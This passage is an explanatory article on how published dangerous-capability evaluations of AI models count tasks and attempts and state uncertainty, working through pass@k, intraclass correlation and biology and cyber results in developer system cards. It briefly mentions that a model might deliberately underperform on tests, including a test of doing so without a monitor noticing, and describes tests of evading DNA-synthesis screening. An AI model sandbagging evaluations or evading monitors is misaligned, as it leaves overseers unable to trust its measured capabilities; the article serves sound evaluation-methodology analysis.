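# How published dangerous-capability results report tasks, attempts and uncertainty

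## What do the numbers in a dangerous-capability result count?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do work that would help someone cause serious harm, such as planning the production of a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. They cannot ask a model to build a real weapon, so they give it substitute tasks. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, describes three steps: naming an unacceptable outcome, listing the strategies that could cause it, and designing "proxy tasks" such that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. In its example, the proxy task for helping with a bioweapon is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development.

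According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model can do well on a proxy measure and still change little in the world. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage work.

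Developers publish many of these results in the report released with a new model (OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs a "system card"; others use "model card"). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts tests by field (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement) and by the level of risk they help to assess, "High" or "Critical". Outside evaluators that publish results include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Gray Swan, a company whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 model releases. Developers' reports also include some outside work. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, another independent tester.

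### Why a low score matters

A developer can show that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs an argument to show that the model lacks one. In what *Safety Cases* calls an inability argument, the developer reasons that a model that fails the proxy tasks could not do the dangerous thing, and is therefore safe in this respect even without restrictions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spells out this inference for cyberattacks. The developer cannot directly prove that its model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities, so it substitutes a claim it can check, for instance that the model scored no higher on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks than a human "Cybersecurity Apprentice" would. The substitution holds only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real work.

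A low score can understate what a model can do. A better prompt can raise its performance considerably, and a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately underperform. *Safety Cases* therefore asks developers to train the model on the proxy tasks and see whether it still fails. Even if testers get the model's best performance, the strength of the evidence from a low score depends on how many times the model failed and on how many different problems it failed.

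*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would rely on models' inability to do dangerous things, and that later ones could not because models would eventually cross the capability thresholds. Models have now done so in some fields, including cybersecurity, where OpenAI places both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the lighter Sol, at its Critical threshold. But developers still make inability claims about higher thresholds and related fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI concluded Sol does not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

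Such conclusions rest on expert judgment as well as scores. Anthropic's conclusion cites recurring weaknesses that limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise. This makes the role of the scores somewhat unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that a later Anthropic model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

### Tasks, attempts and two kinds of 30%

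Percentages in these documents do not all measure the same thing. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a news report on the GPT-6.2 release, gives two results from OpenAI's cybersecurity testing. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor. No model broke into a fully protected target, leaving the 15 hardest challenges unsolved. The 53.5% is a share of attempts, while the 15 is a number of problems. The 53.5% alone does not show whether Astra exploited about half of the flaws every time or all of them about half the time.

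A task is one distinct problem or question, which some authors call an item. A suite is the set of tasks that make up one test. An attempt is one try by the model at one task, also commonly called a run, trial or sample. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Testers therefore often give it several attempts at each task. The per-task outcomes are the number of successes and the number of attempts for each task.

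A hypothetical suite has 20 tasks with 10 attempts at each, and 60 of the 200 attempts succeed. Here are two ways that could happen.

In case A, the model has a 3-in-10 chance of success on every attempt at every task, so it succeeds about three times in ten attempts on each of the 20 tasks. In case B, the model solves six tasks on all ten attempts and never solves the other fourteen.

A developer would publish 30% for both cases. This figure is usually called pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. In case A it is the average of twenty success rates of about 30%, and in case B it is the average of six success rates of 100% and fourteen of 0%.

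When a model may attempt each task more than once, its result can be reported as pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

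Running exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so Chen and colleagues made more attempts than they needed (200 per problem) and used this estimator for each task:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts at the task, and c is the number that succeeded. C(n, k) is the number of ways to draw k of the n attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those draws that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random draw contains only failures, and one minus the fraction is the chance that it contains at least one success. If a task has fewer than k failures, every draw contains a success and the estimate is 1. The suite's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

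For a task in case A with exactly three successes in ten attempts, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The only possible draw of ten is the full set, which includes three successes, so pass@10 is 100%. Real counts would vary around three, and occasionally a task would have no successes. If each attempt has a 3-in-10 chance of success, the true chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. In case B, extra attempts do not help, so pass@2 and pass@10 are both 30%.

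Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the measured success rate, gives a result that is too low on average. With ten attempts at a task whose true success rate is 30%, the formula averages about 90% for pass@10, but the correct value is 97%. Applying it to the published average of a whole suite can produce a much larger error in the other direction. In case B it turns 30% into 97%, although the model will never solve more than six of the 20 tasks.

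Most real suites fall between the two cases. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Given ten attempts, Codex would solve the second problem about 84% of the time and the third about 5%.

Whether pass@1 or pass@k is the better guide to danger depends on whether the person using the model can recognise a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of picking the best of k attempts with the help of an oracle that already knows the right tests. An attacker whose exploit either runs or crashes has something like that oracle, and can keep trying for as long as the target allows repeated attempts. Within ten tries, that attacker can exploit nearly every target in case A, but fourteen targets remain out of reach in case B. A novice with ten draft laboratory protocols, one of them sound, may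 be unable to tell which one it is, so pass@1 is closer to the novice's situation.

### How much evidence is in 200 attempts?

The two cases also differ in how uncertain the 30% is. A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between an estimate and the true value. For n independent attempts with success rate p, it is the square root of p(1−p)/n, or 3.2 percentage points for 200 attempts at 30%. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For large samples it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it would run from 24% to 36%.

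That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. In case B they are not, because every attempt at a task has the same result as the first. A developer who had made only one attempt per task, 20 in all, would have published the same 30%, so the other 180 attempts added no information about the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers, because several answers to the same question are not independent draws. He recommends averaging the attempts within each task first, then computing the standard error across the task averages. For case B that gives a little over 10 points, more than three times the pooled figure.

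Attempts at one task resemble each other because the same model faces the same obstacle with the same knowledge each time. Repeating a task helps show how much its results vary by chance, but gives very little information about how the model would perform on other tasks.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, r. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues at the search company You.com define it in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) as the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency within a task. It is 0 in case A, where the task makes no difference, and 1 in case B, where each task is always solved or never solved. If r is 0.5 and the suite's score is 30%, another attempt at the same task succeeds 65% of the time after a success and 15% of the time after a failure.

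From r follows the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision as the attempts actually made. For N tasks and K attempts at each:

effective sample size = NK / (1 + (K−1)r)

This follows from splitting the variance of the score into two parts, B/N and W/(NK), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance within a task. Only adding tasks shrinks the first part, while adding either tasks or attempts shrinks the second. Since r is B/(B+W), the two parts add up to the variance from NK independent attempts, (B+W)/(NK), multiplied by 1 + (K−1)r. Survey researchers call this multiplier the "design effect", and they face the same problem when they interview ten members of one household. It matters here when the question is how the model does on tasks of this kind, rather than on these 20 alone.

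For the invented suite the results are as follows.

| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (case A) | 200 | 3.2 points | 24% to 36% |
| r = 0.5 | about 36 | 7.6 points | 15% to 45% |
| r = 1 (case B) | 20 | 10.2 points | 10% to 50% |

The intervals in the lower rows are rough, because the 1.96 rule is meant for large samples and 20 is a small one, but they still show why uncertainty matters to an inability argument. Suppose the developer had adopted the illustrative threshold from *Safety Cases*, a score above 50%. In case A, the model is far from that threshold. In case B, the interval reaches it, and a different set of 20 tasks from the same source might have put the model on the other side.

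Extra attempts at the same tasks cannot fully make up for having few tasks. As the number of attempts per task (K) grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of N/r, where N is the number of tasks and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 20 tasks and r = 0.5, the ceiling is 40, so going from ten attempts per task to a hundred adds the equivalent of only about three independent attempts. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from zero to one, which makes r one third. Making two attempts at each task instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

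With a fixed total number of attempts, it is better to add tasks than to repeat each task more times. Mustahsan and colleagues find that 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts spread over ten tasks. Their calculation assumes that variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, which corresponds to an r of 0.83 and is higher than the values they measured, but the reduction is still 65% at an r of 0.5. Adding tasks is not always possible, however, because good dangerous-capability tasks have to be written by experts and are scarce.

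Mustahsan and colleagues ran models with search tools up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants that call for reasoning and tool use, and found values of r from 0.30 to 0.77. In the invented suite, the 200 attempts would be worth about 54 independent ones at r = 0.30 and about 25 at r = 0.77. The value also varied by model. On the hardest GAIA questions, r was 0.30 for a search version of GPT-4o, which got 6.6% right, and 0.63 for GPT-5, which got 44.2% right. So an r measured on an older model is a poor guide to the r of a newer one, even on the same tasks.

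Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found still stronger dependence when they had seven openly available models judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all their settings, a standard error that treated the ten as independent was about 2.7 times too small. These were fairly small models sorting short texts, and GAIA is not a test of dangerous capabilities either, so the r of a cyberattack or biology suite has to be estimated from that suite's own per-task outcomes rather than taken from any of these figures.

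### Five facts behind a score

To judge how much independent evidence a published score holds, a reader needs five facts.

1. The number of tasks. This limits the effective sample size whenever tasks differ in difficulty, however many attempts the testers made.
2. The number of attempts per task. Without it a reader cannot tell 200 tasks tried once from 20 tasks tried ten times.
3. How the testers combined the attempts. In case A the same 200 attempts yield 30% as pass@1 and close to 100% as pass@10.
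4. The per-task outcomes. Twenty pairs of numbers, successes and attempts for each task, are enough to separate case A from case B, to compute pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts, and to estimate r. They also contain the first two facts.
5. What the error bar covers. "30% ± 6" and "30% ± 20" can both describe case B, depending on whether the developer counted 200 attempts or 20 tasks, and an error bar may in any case refer only to the tasks in the suite or to the wider class of tasks that they represent.

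## What do AI developers' own reports state?

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra show most of the ways in which developers now report a dangerous-capability score. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But developers carry many tests over from one card to the next. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, three cyber tests described below.

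Some developers divide the material differently. Google DeepMind publishes short model cards and separate reports under its safety framework. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. xAI reports its capability tests for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation in the model card itself, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

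The table covers the main tests in the Opus 5 and Astra cards. It is based on the cards' text and captions, so "not described" in the last column means that neither explains an error bar, even if a chart shows one. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for the design of its older biology and AI-research tests, so those cards may contain some of the missing details.

| Test | Developer | Tasks | Attempts per task | How the developer combined attempts | Per-task outcomes | Error bar or spread |
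|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | Anthropic | 2 | not stated | highest snapshot | a score for each task | not described |
| VCT (virology questions) | Anthropic | not stated | not stated | highest snapshot | no | not described |
| DNA screening evasion | Anthropic | 10 pathogens | not stated | highest snapshot | total only | not described |
| RNA sequence design | Anthropic | 1 | 8 | mean and median | most runs plotted | range of runs |
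| Virus-shell prediction | Anthropic | 1 set of 1,000 sequences | 8 in each of 5 conditions | mean | runs plotted | box plot of runs |
| Virology troubleshooting | OpenAI | 322 | not stated | one percentage | no | not described |
| ProtocolQA | OpenAI | 108 | not stated | one percentage | no | not described |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI | 60 | not stated | one percentage | no | not described |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | 156, from 52 protocols | not stated | one percentage | no | not described |
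| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 41 | 5 in each of 2 set-ups | mean, best of 3 pooled, total | no | not described |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 41 | 5 | best of 5 pooled | implied by a score of 100% | not described |
| OSS-Fuzz | Anthropic | about 830 | not stated | share of targets | counts at the top grades | not described |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | 50 | 5 | share of all 250 attempts | no | not described |
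| CyScenarioBench | Anthropic | 9 | not stated | average over tasks | no | not described |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 262, from 19 programs | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | no | not described |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | 22 | not stated | number of targets solved | totals for 3 categories | not described |
| AI-research tasks | Anthropic | 6 results | not stated | best, highest or average | a score for each task | not described |
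| Research debugging | OpenAI | 41 | not stated | one percentage | no | not described |

### Biology scores near a threshold

Anthropic has three ways of testing whether a model can help with known biological weapons. The first is a pair of long-form virology tasks, in which the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable and reports each task separately. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. Anthropic does not indicate how much either score would change if the model tried again. If scores typically changed by 0.05 between attempts, 0.802 would be very weak evidence that the model's average is above 0.80. This uncertainty hardly matters for Opus 5, because Anthropic already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards.

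The second test, VCT, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Opus 5 scored 0.59. Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model in this field, scored 0.56, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, and human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic's card does not give the number of questions, but OpenAI describes a set of 322 from the same supplier, the nonprofit SecureBio, with the same expert average. If Anthropic asked all 322 questions once each, the standard error of Opus 5's score is about 2.7 percentage points. On that assumption, its 37-point lead over the experts and 12-point gain over Opus 4.8 are too large to be explained by chance. Its 3-point lead over Mythos 5 could be due to chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. Both models presumably answered the same questions, so the true figure is probably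 smaller, but calculating it requires both models' results on each question.

In the third test, the model tries to design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus but get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Anthropic defines two levels of concern. A model reaches the lower level if it evades at least one screening method for all ten pathogens, and the higher level if it evades every method for at least one pathogen. Opus 5 produced viable designs that evaded at least one method for seven of the ten pathogens, so it did not reach the lower level. The text gives no result for the higher level, which a model could in principle reach by succeeding on one pathogen and failing on the other nine.

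The missing number of attempts matters because the lower level concerns only these ten pathogens, and the model might have managed the remaining three with more tries. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance per attempt on each of those three and always succeeds on the other seven. With one attempt per pathogen, it would reach the threshold less than 1% of the time. With ten attempts per pathogen, if one success is enough, it would reach the threshold 71% of the time. A result of seven out of ten is therefore much more reassuring if the model had ten attempts per pathogen than if it had one, but a reader cannot tell how many it had. Anthropic adds that it is not confident that differences between models on this test carry over to real attempts at evading screening.

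### The highest score of several snapshots

Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, at different points in its training. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Opus 5 and on a "helpful-only" version without harmlessness safeguards. For each test, it reported the highest score across the snapshots as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's capability.

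The highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If a number of snapshots are equally able and their scores vary independently along a bell curve, the highest score lies above the true value by this much on average:

| Snapshots | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 3 | 0.85 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.16 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |

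The standard error in this table covers only chance variation that differs between snapshots. Questions that happen to be easy are easy for every snapshot, so picking the highest score does not add to the error they cause. For VCT, with 322 questions, one attempt at each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.9 points. The highest score would then be too high by about 1.6 points on average with three snapshots and about 3.0 points with ten, which equals Opus 5's entire lead over Mythos 5. The bias would largely cancel if Anthropic had picked the Mythos 5 score from the same number of snapshots, but the biology section does not give the number of snapshots for either model.

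Snapshots can also differ in real ability, in which case the highest score is due partly to a better model and partly to luck. But different snapshots may do best on different tests. Taken together, the scores in a card may therefore show more ability than any single snapshot has, including the released one.

When a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous capability, reporting the highest score is a cautious bias because it makes that argument harder to support. The highest score is still not an upper limit on the model's ability. Three equally able snapshots will all score below their true ability one time in eight, and the tests may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

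The usual confidence interval is valid only if the developer chose which score to report before seeing the results, so it does not suit the highest of several scores. Developers could solve much of this problem by publishing an interval for every snapshot. The highest upper limit would then be a valid, if slightly cautious, upper limit for the most capable snapshot, without further correction.

OpenAI does something similar on a smaller scale. In one of its tests, the model has to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein called SHP2. Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI put the higher score in its table, but the text gives both, so readers can see that the choice mattered little.

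### One problem tried eight times

To test whether models could help with novel weapons (CB-2), Anthropic used two tests developed with Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with experimental scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people since 2018. Each model made eight attempts with a two-hour budget. Anthropic's first benchmark was an average score above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and its second was an average above the best participant's score. Opus 5 passed the first benchmark on both prediction and design. On a newer measure, which covers only predictions for the best sequences, one of its eight attempts beat the top human.

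This is more detail than most tests in the card receive. The chart shows individual attempts but leaves out any that fell below the human median, so readers can't see how bad the model's worst attempts were. It also shows the range from the lowest to the highest attempt. Adding attempts can widen this range but never narrow it, unlike a confidence interval, which narrows with more attempts, so the range is easy to misread as an error bar. For eight draws from a normal distribution, the range averages about 2.8 standard deviations.

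All eight attempts are at the same problem. They show how consistently Opus 5 solves it and support Anthropic's comparison with people who were given the same problem, but not how much the model's performance would change on a different design problem. In the effective sample size formula, N is 1, and a reader cannot estimate r. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, calling the test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design novel sequences.

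In the second Dyno test, the model predicts which of 1,000 modified virus shells will assemble correctly. The shells come from adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that gene therapies use as carriers. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen working shell a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one. Anthropic ran eight attempts in each of five conditions, which differed in the data and tools available. Using only its own reasoning, Opus 5 beat the benchmark, a simple use of an existing protein model. Testing 1,000 sequences makes each attempt's score fairly stable, but the result is weak evidence about other proteins because all the sequences are small changes to the same shell.

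On these automated tests Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model for CB-2 purposes, partly because of a protein-design trial. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at two effort settings. In one run it gave up on the selectivity goal partway through and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered none.

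Three runs of one task therefore helped to outweigh a set of tests with many more attempts. If both models had the same one-in-three chance of finishing, Mythos 5 would succeed in its one run and Opus 5 would fail both of its runs about 15% of the time. The trial also used an early snapshot, whereas the automated scores came from the best snapshot. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. It has other grounds for its view, including several occasions when Opus 5 ran out of time while debugging its own checks. The conclusion may well be right, but readers have to rely largely on the company's judgment.

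Tests with human participants have a similar problem. thezvi quotes results from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. If these were 16 independent opinions, a 95% interval would run from about 57% to 93%. But participants worked in teams, and teammates are likely to agree, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

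### Refusals and consensus answers

OpenAI gives the number of questions, a human baseline and two scores for each of the four biology tests it uses for its High threshold. Astra refuses some questions or answers them only in part, so OpenAI calculates a second score that counts those responses as correct.

| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
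| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes which side of the threshold Astra is on for the tacit-knowledge test, but not for three other tests. The two tacit-knowledge percentages come from 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers and six wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excludes refusals in this way. OpenAI's rule gives the highest score the model could have reached, so it is reasonable for a developer that wants to avoid underestimating danger. Publishing both figures is better still, because readers can then apply either rule.

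OpenAI does not state in the text how many times Astra attempted each question, but the decimals in the scores allow a partial inference. On the virology questions, 179 correct answers out of 322 would be 55.59%, and 180 would be 55.90%. The published 55.78% lies between them, so OpenAI must have averaged more than one attempt at some questions or left some responses out. The ProtocolQA score matches 134 correct answers in 324 attempts, which would be three attempts per question. This is plausible, but other combinations also fit.

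The 80% threshold for the tacit-knowledge test is a consensus score. OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and checked whether it was right. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's, so Astra had to match a panel to reach this threshold, whereas ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench compare it with an 80th-percentile individual.

Developers can also use consensus scoring, where they collect many answers to a question from a model and grade only the most common one. If a model picks the right option on a four-option question half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the three wrong ones, the right option will be the most common of 32 answers about 98% of the time. If half its answers go to one wrong option and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, the most common answer will almost never be right. Consensus scoring therefore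 pushes the result on each question towards always right or always wrong. The 32 answers produce one graded result, so a developer that counts them separately overstates its sample size by a factor of 32.

Consensus suits a user who cannot tell which answer is right but can ask repeatedly and go with the majority, while pass@k suits a user who can recognise a success.

### The same cyber test with different scoring rules

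Both companies use ExploitBench, which has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities on the way from triggering a bug to running code of the attacker's choice, rather than recording a simple pass or fail. Both companies make five attempts per vulnerability and report a "Cap" percentage, but they calculate it differently.

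Anthropic picks three of the five attempts at each vulnerability at random, counts the share of the 16 capabilities that the model captured across those three, and averages over the vulnerabilities. Opus 5 scored 70% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. OpenAI uses all five attempts and gives full credit for a vulnerability if any attempt ends in code execution. Astra scored 100%. If exactly one of the five attempts reaches code execution, OpenAI's rule always gives full credit, while a random three include that attempt only 60% of the time. Part of the gap between 78% and 100% could therefore come from the scoring, but calculating how much would require the outcomes for each vulnerability.

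Anthropic also reports 99 complete exploits for Opus 5 and 132 for Mythos 5. These figures count successful attempts, since there are only 41 vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability had ten attempts across two set-ups, one of which prompted the model to keep going when it stopped early. Opus 5's 99 successes could come from as few as 10 vulnerabilities or from all 41. A defender would want to know which, because in the first case the model failed every attempt on about three quarters of the vulnerabilities.

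In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser and five attempts at each. Opus 5 built a working exploit in 131 of the 250 attempts (52.4%), Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 4.8 in 22. These totals leave open how many categories Opus 5 succeeded in, which could be anywhere from 27 to all 50. The standard error of the 52.4% is 3.2 points if the 250 attempts are independent and 7.1 points if all five attempts at a category always give the same result. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are 36 points apart, so Anthropic's ranking of the two holds under either assumption.

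Counting categories may still overstate the evidence, because many attempts could use the same bug. Each prompt names one category as a starting point, but the model then surveys the available crashes and picks one to develop. OpenAI observed something similar on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, so it exploited a different, publicly known one that it recalled. When one method can solve several tasks, a suite has fewer independent tasks than its published count.

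Some suites also group related tasks by design. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, the model tries to find and exploit flaws starting from about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. SRE-Bench, in OpenAI's card, has 262 compiled programs for the model to reverse engineer, derived from only 19 originals. Both companies state the number of projects or originals, so a reader can treat those as the units of analysis. Opus 5 had some success on 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points if the 830 targets are independent, but about 2.7 if all targets in a project succeed or fail together. Mythos 5 reached 80%, so the two models are level at finding flaws. Anthropic infers that Opus 5 is weaker at exploiting them because it produced four complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13. The OSS-Fuzz counts alone are weak evidence for this, since two equally good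 models would split 17 exploits at least that unevenly about 5% of the time by chance. The Firefox result makes Anthropic's inference much more convincing.

CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios by the security company Irregular, appears in both cards. Anthropic used nine challenges and reports that Opus 5 "completed 33.7% of all challenges". Anthropic explains that this figure is a solve rate averaged over the nine, so it could come from solving about three challenges every time or from partial success on all nine. The scores for two older models, 3.3% and 24.4%, match 3 and 22 successes in 90 attempts, or ten per challenge. The scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 (47.0%) do not match any whole number of successes in 90 attempts, and the card does not give the number of attempts.

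Irregular's own results for Astra, which OpenAI includes in its report, are easier to interpret. Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded on 59% of attempts on average. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Together, the two measures show that Astra can solve most of the challenges but often fails on a given attempt.

OpenAI likewise reports two measures for SRE-Bench, pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 programs (about 260) and Sol solved 68.7% (about 180). OpenAI describes pass@4 as the "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", which is slightly ambiguous. It could mean pass@k in the usual sense, or the best overall score among four passes through the suite, which would normally be lower.

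OpenAI comes closer to reporting per-task outcomes for Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets inspired by the software in its own systems. Astra broke four of five runtimes, five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies, while Sol broke a single runtime. This breakdown shows where Astra is strong, which its overall score of 45.5% does not, but OpenAI again omits the number of attempts at each target.

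Headline figures from successive cards can't be compared directly because developers keep changing the tests and scoring rules, though for sensible reasons. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden string) and another older suite, CVE-Bench, because recent models score too close to the maximum. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym for the same reason. OpenAI also changed its ExploitBench scoring after the GPT-5.6 Sol card, which raised scores slightly, and replaced the public grader for a test on finding vulnerabilities because that grader made errors. OpenAI warns against comparing current safety scores with those in earlier cards.

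### Tests of AI research

Anthropic used to treat its automated AI-research tasks as "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that failed them clearly could not speed up AI development by much. Recent models exceed the top human thresholds on all but two tasks, so the company no longer relies on the suite. It still publishes the results, but it combines attempts differently across tasks. It reports the best speed-up for the task of speeding up low-level code, an average for one model-training task, and the highest score for a robot-control task. A best result rises with the number of attempts, so the 449-fold speed-up for Opus 5 and the 431-fold one for Mythos 5 are comparable only if both models had the same number of attempts.

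On one forecasting task in this group, where lower error is better, Opus 5 scored 5.68 and missed the threshold of 5.3. Mythos 5 had scored 4.51, and the older Opus 4.7 had scored 4.78. The card reports no spread or other information that would show whether Opus 5 is worse at forecasting or had an unlucky run.

Anthropic reports its combined capability index much more fully. Opus 5 scores 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3 based on 40 benchmarks, and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. A caption explains the calculation, in which the company fitted its statistical model 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic describes the two models as "statistically indistinguishable", but does not say this about the similarly small gap on VCT.

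OpenAI's main test in this field uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41, and OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold for High capability. The text does not give the threshold. If it were 80%, one more solved bug would have taken Astra past it. With 41 tasks the standard error is at least 6 points, so readers need to know the threshold to judge whether Astra's score is clearly below it.

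### What developers usually state and what they leave out

Developers usually state the number of tasks, though Anthropic omits the number of VCT questions. Developers often also state the human score or threshold that they compare the model with. They state the number of attempts less often, mainly for cyber tests and for tests with a few long tasks, where that number is part of the design. When they do, they usually also state the rule for combining attempts.

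Developers' reports almost never give the number of successes and attempts for each task. A few results come close, such as the plotted RNA attempts and the three categories in Sandbox Bench. The sections on dangerous capabilities also rarely include error bars with an explanation, outside Anthropic's capability index.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals in the same card for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. It also tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing. The captions for that test report 400 questions or 50 coding tasks, with three attempts at each, and name the formula behind the error bars. OpenAI can therefore report these details, but its captions and text do not give all of them for any of the biology or cyber scores that it compares with its risk thresholds.

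A longer report does not necessarily describe tasks, attempts and uncertainty more fully. In a comparison of company disclosures from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on severe risks in Anthropic's 122-page card for Claude 4. The Opus 5 card reports its whole VCT result in one sentence and a chart. It omits the number of questions, attempts and snapshots, which would have fit in one more sentence.

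## What do independent evaluators state?

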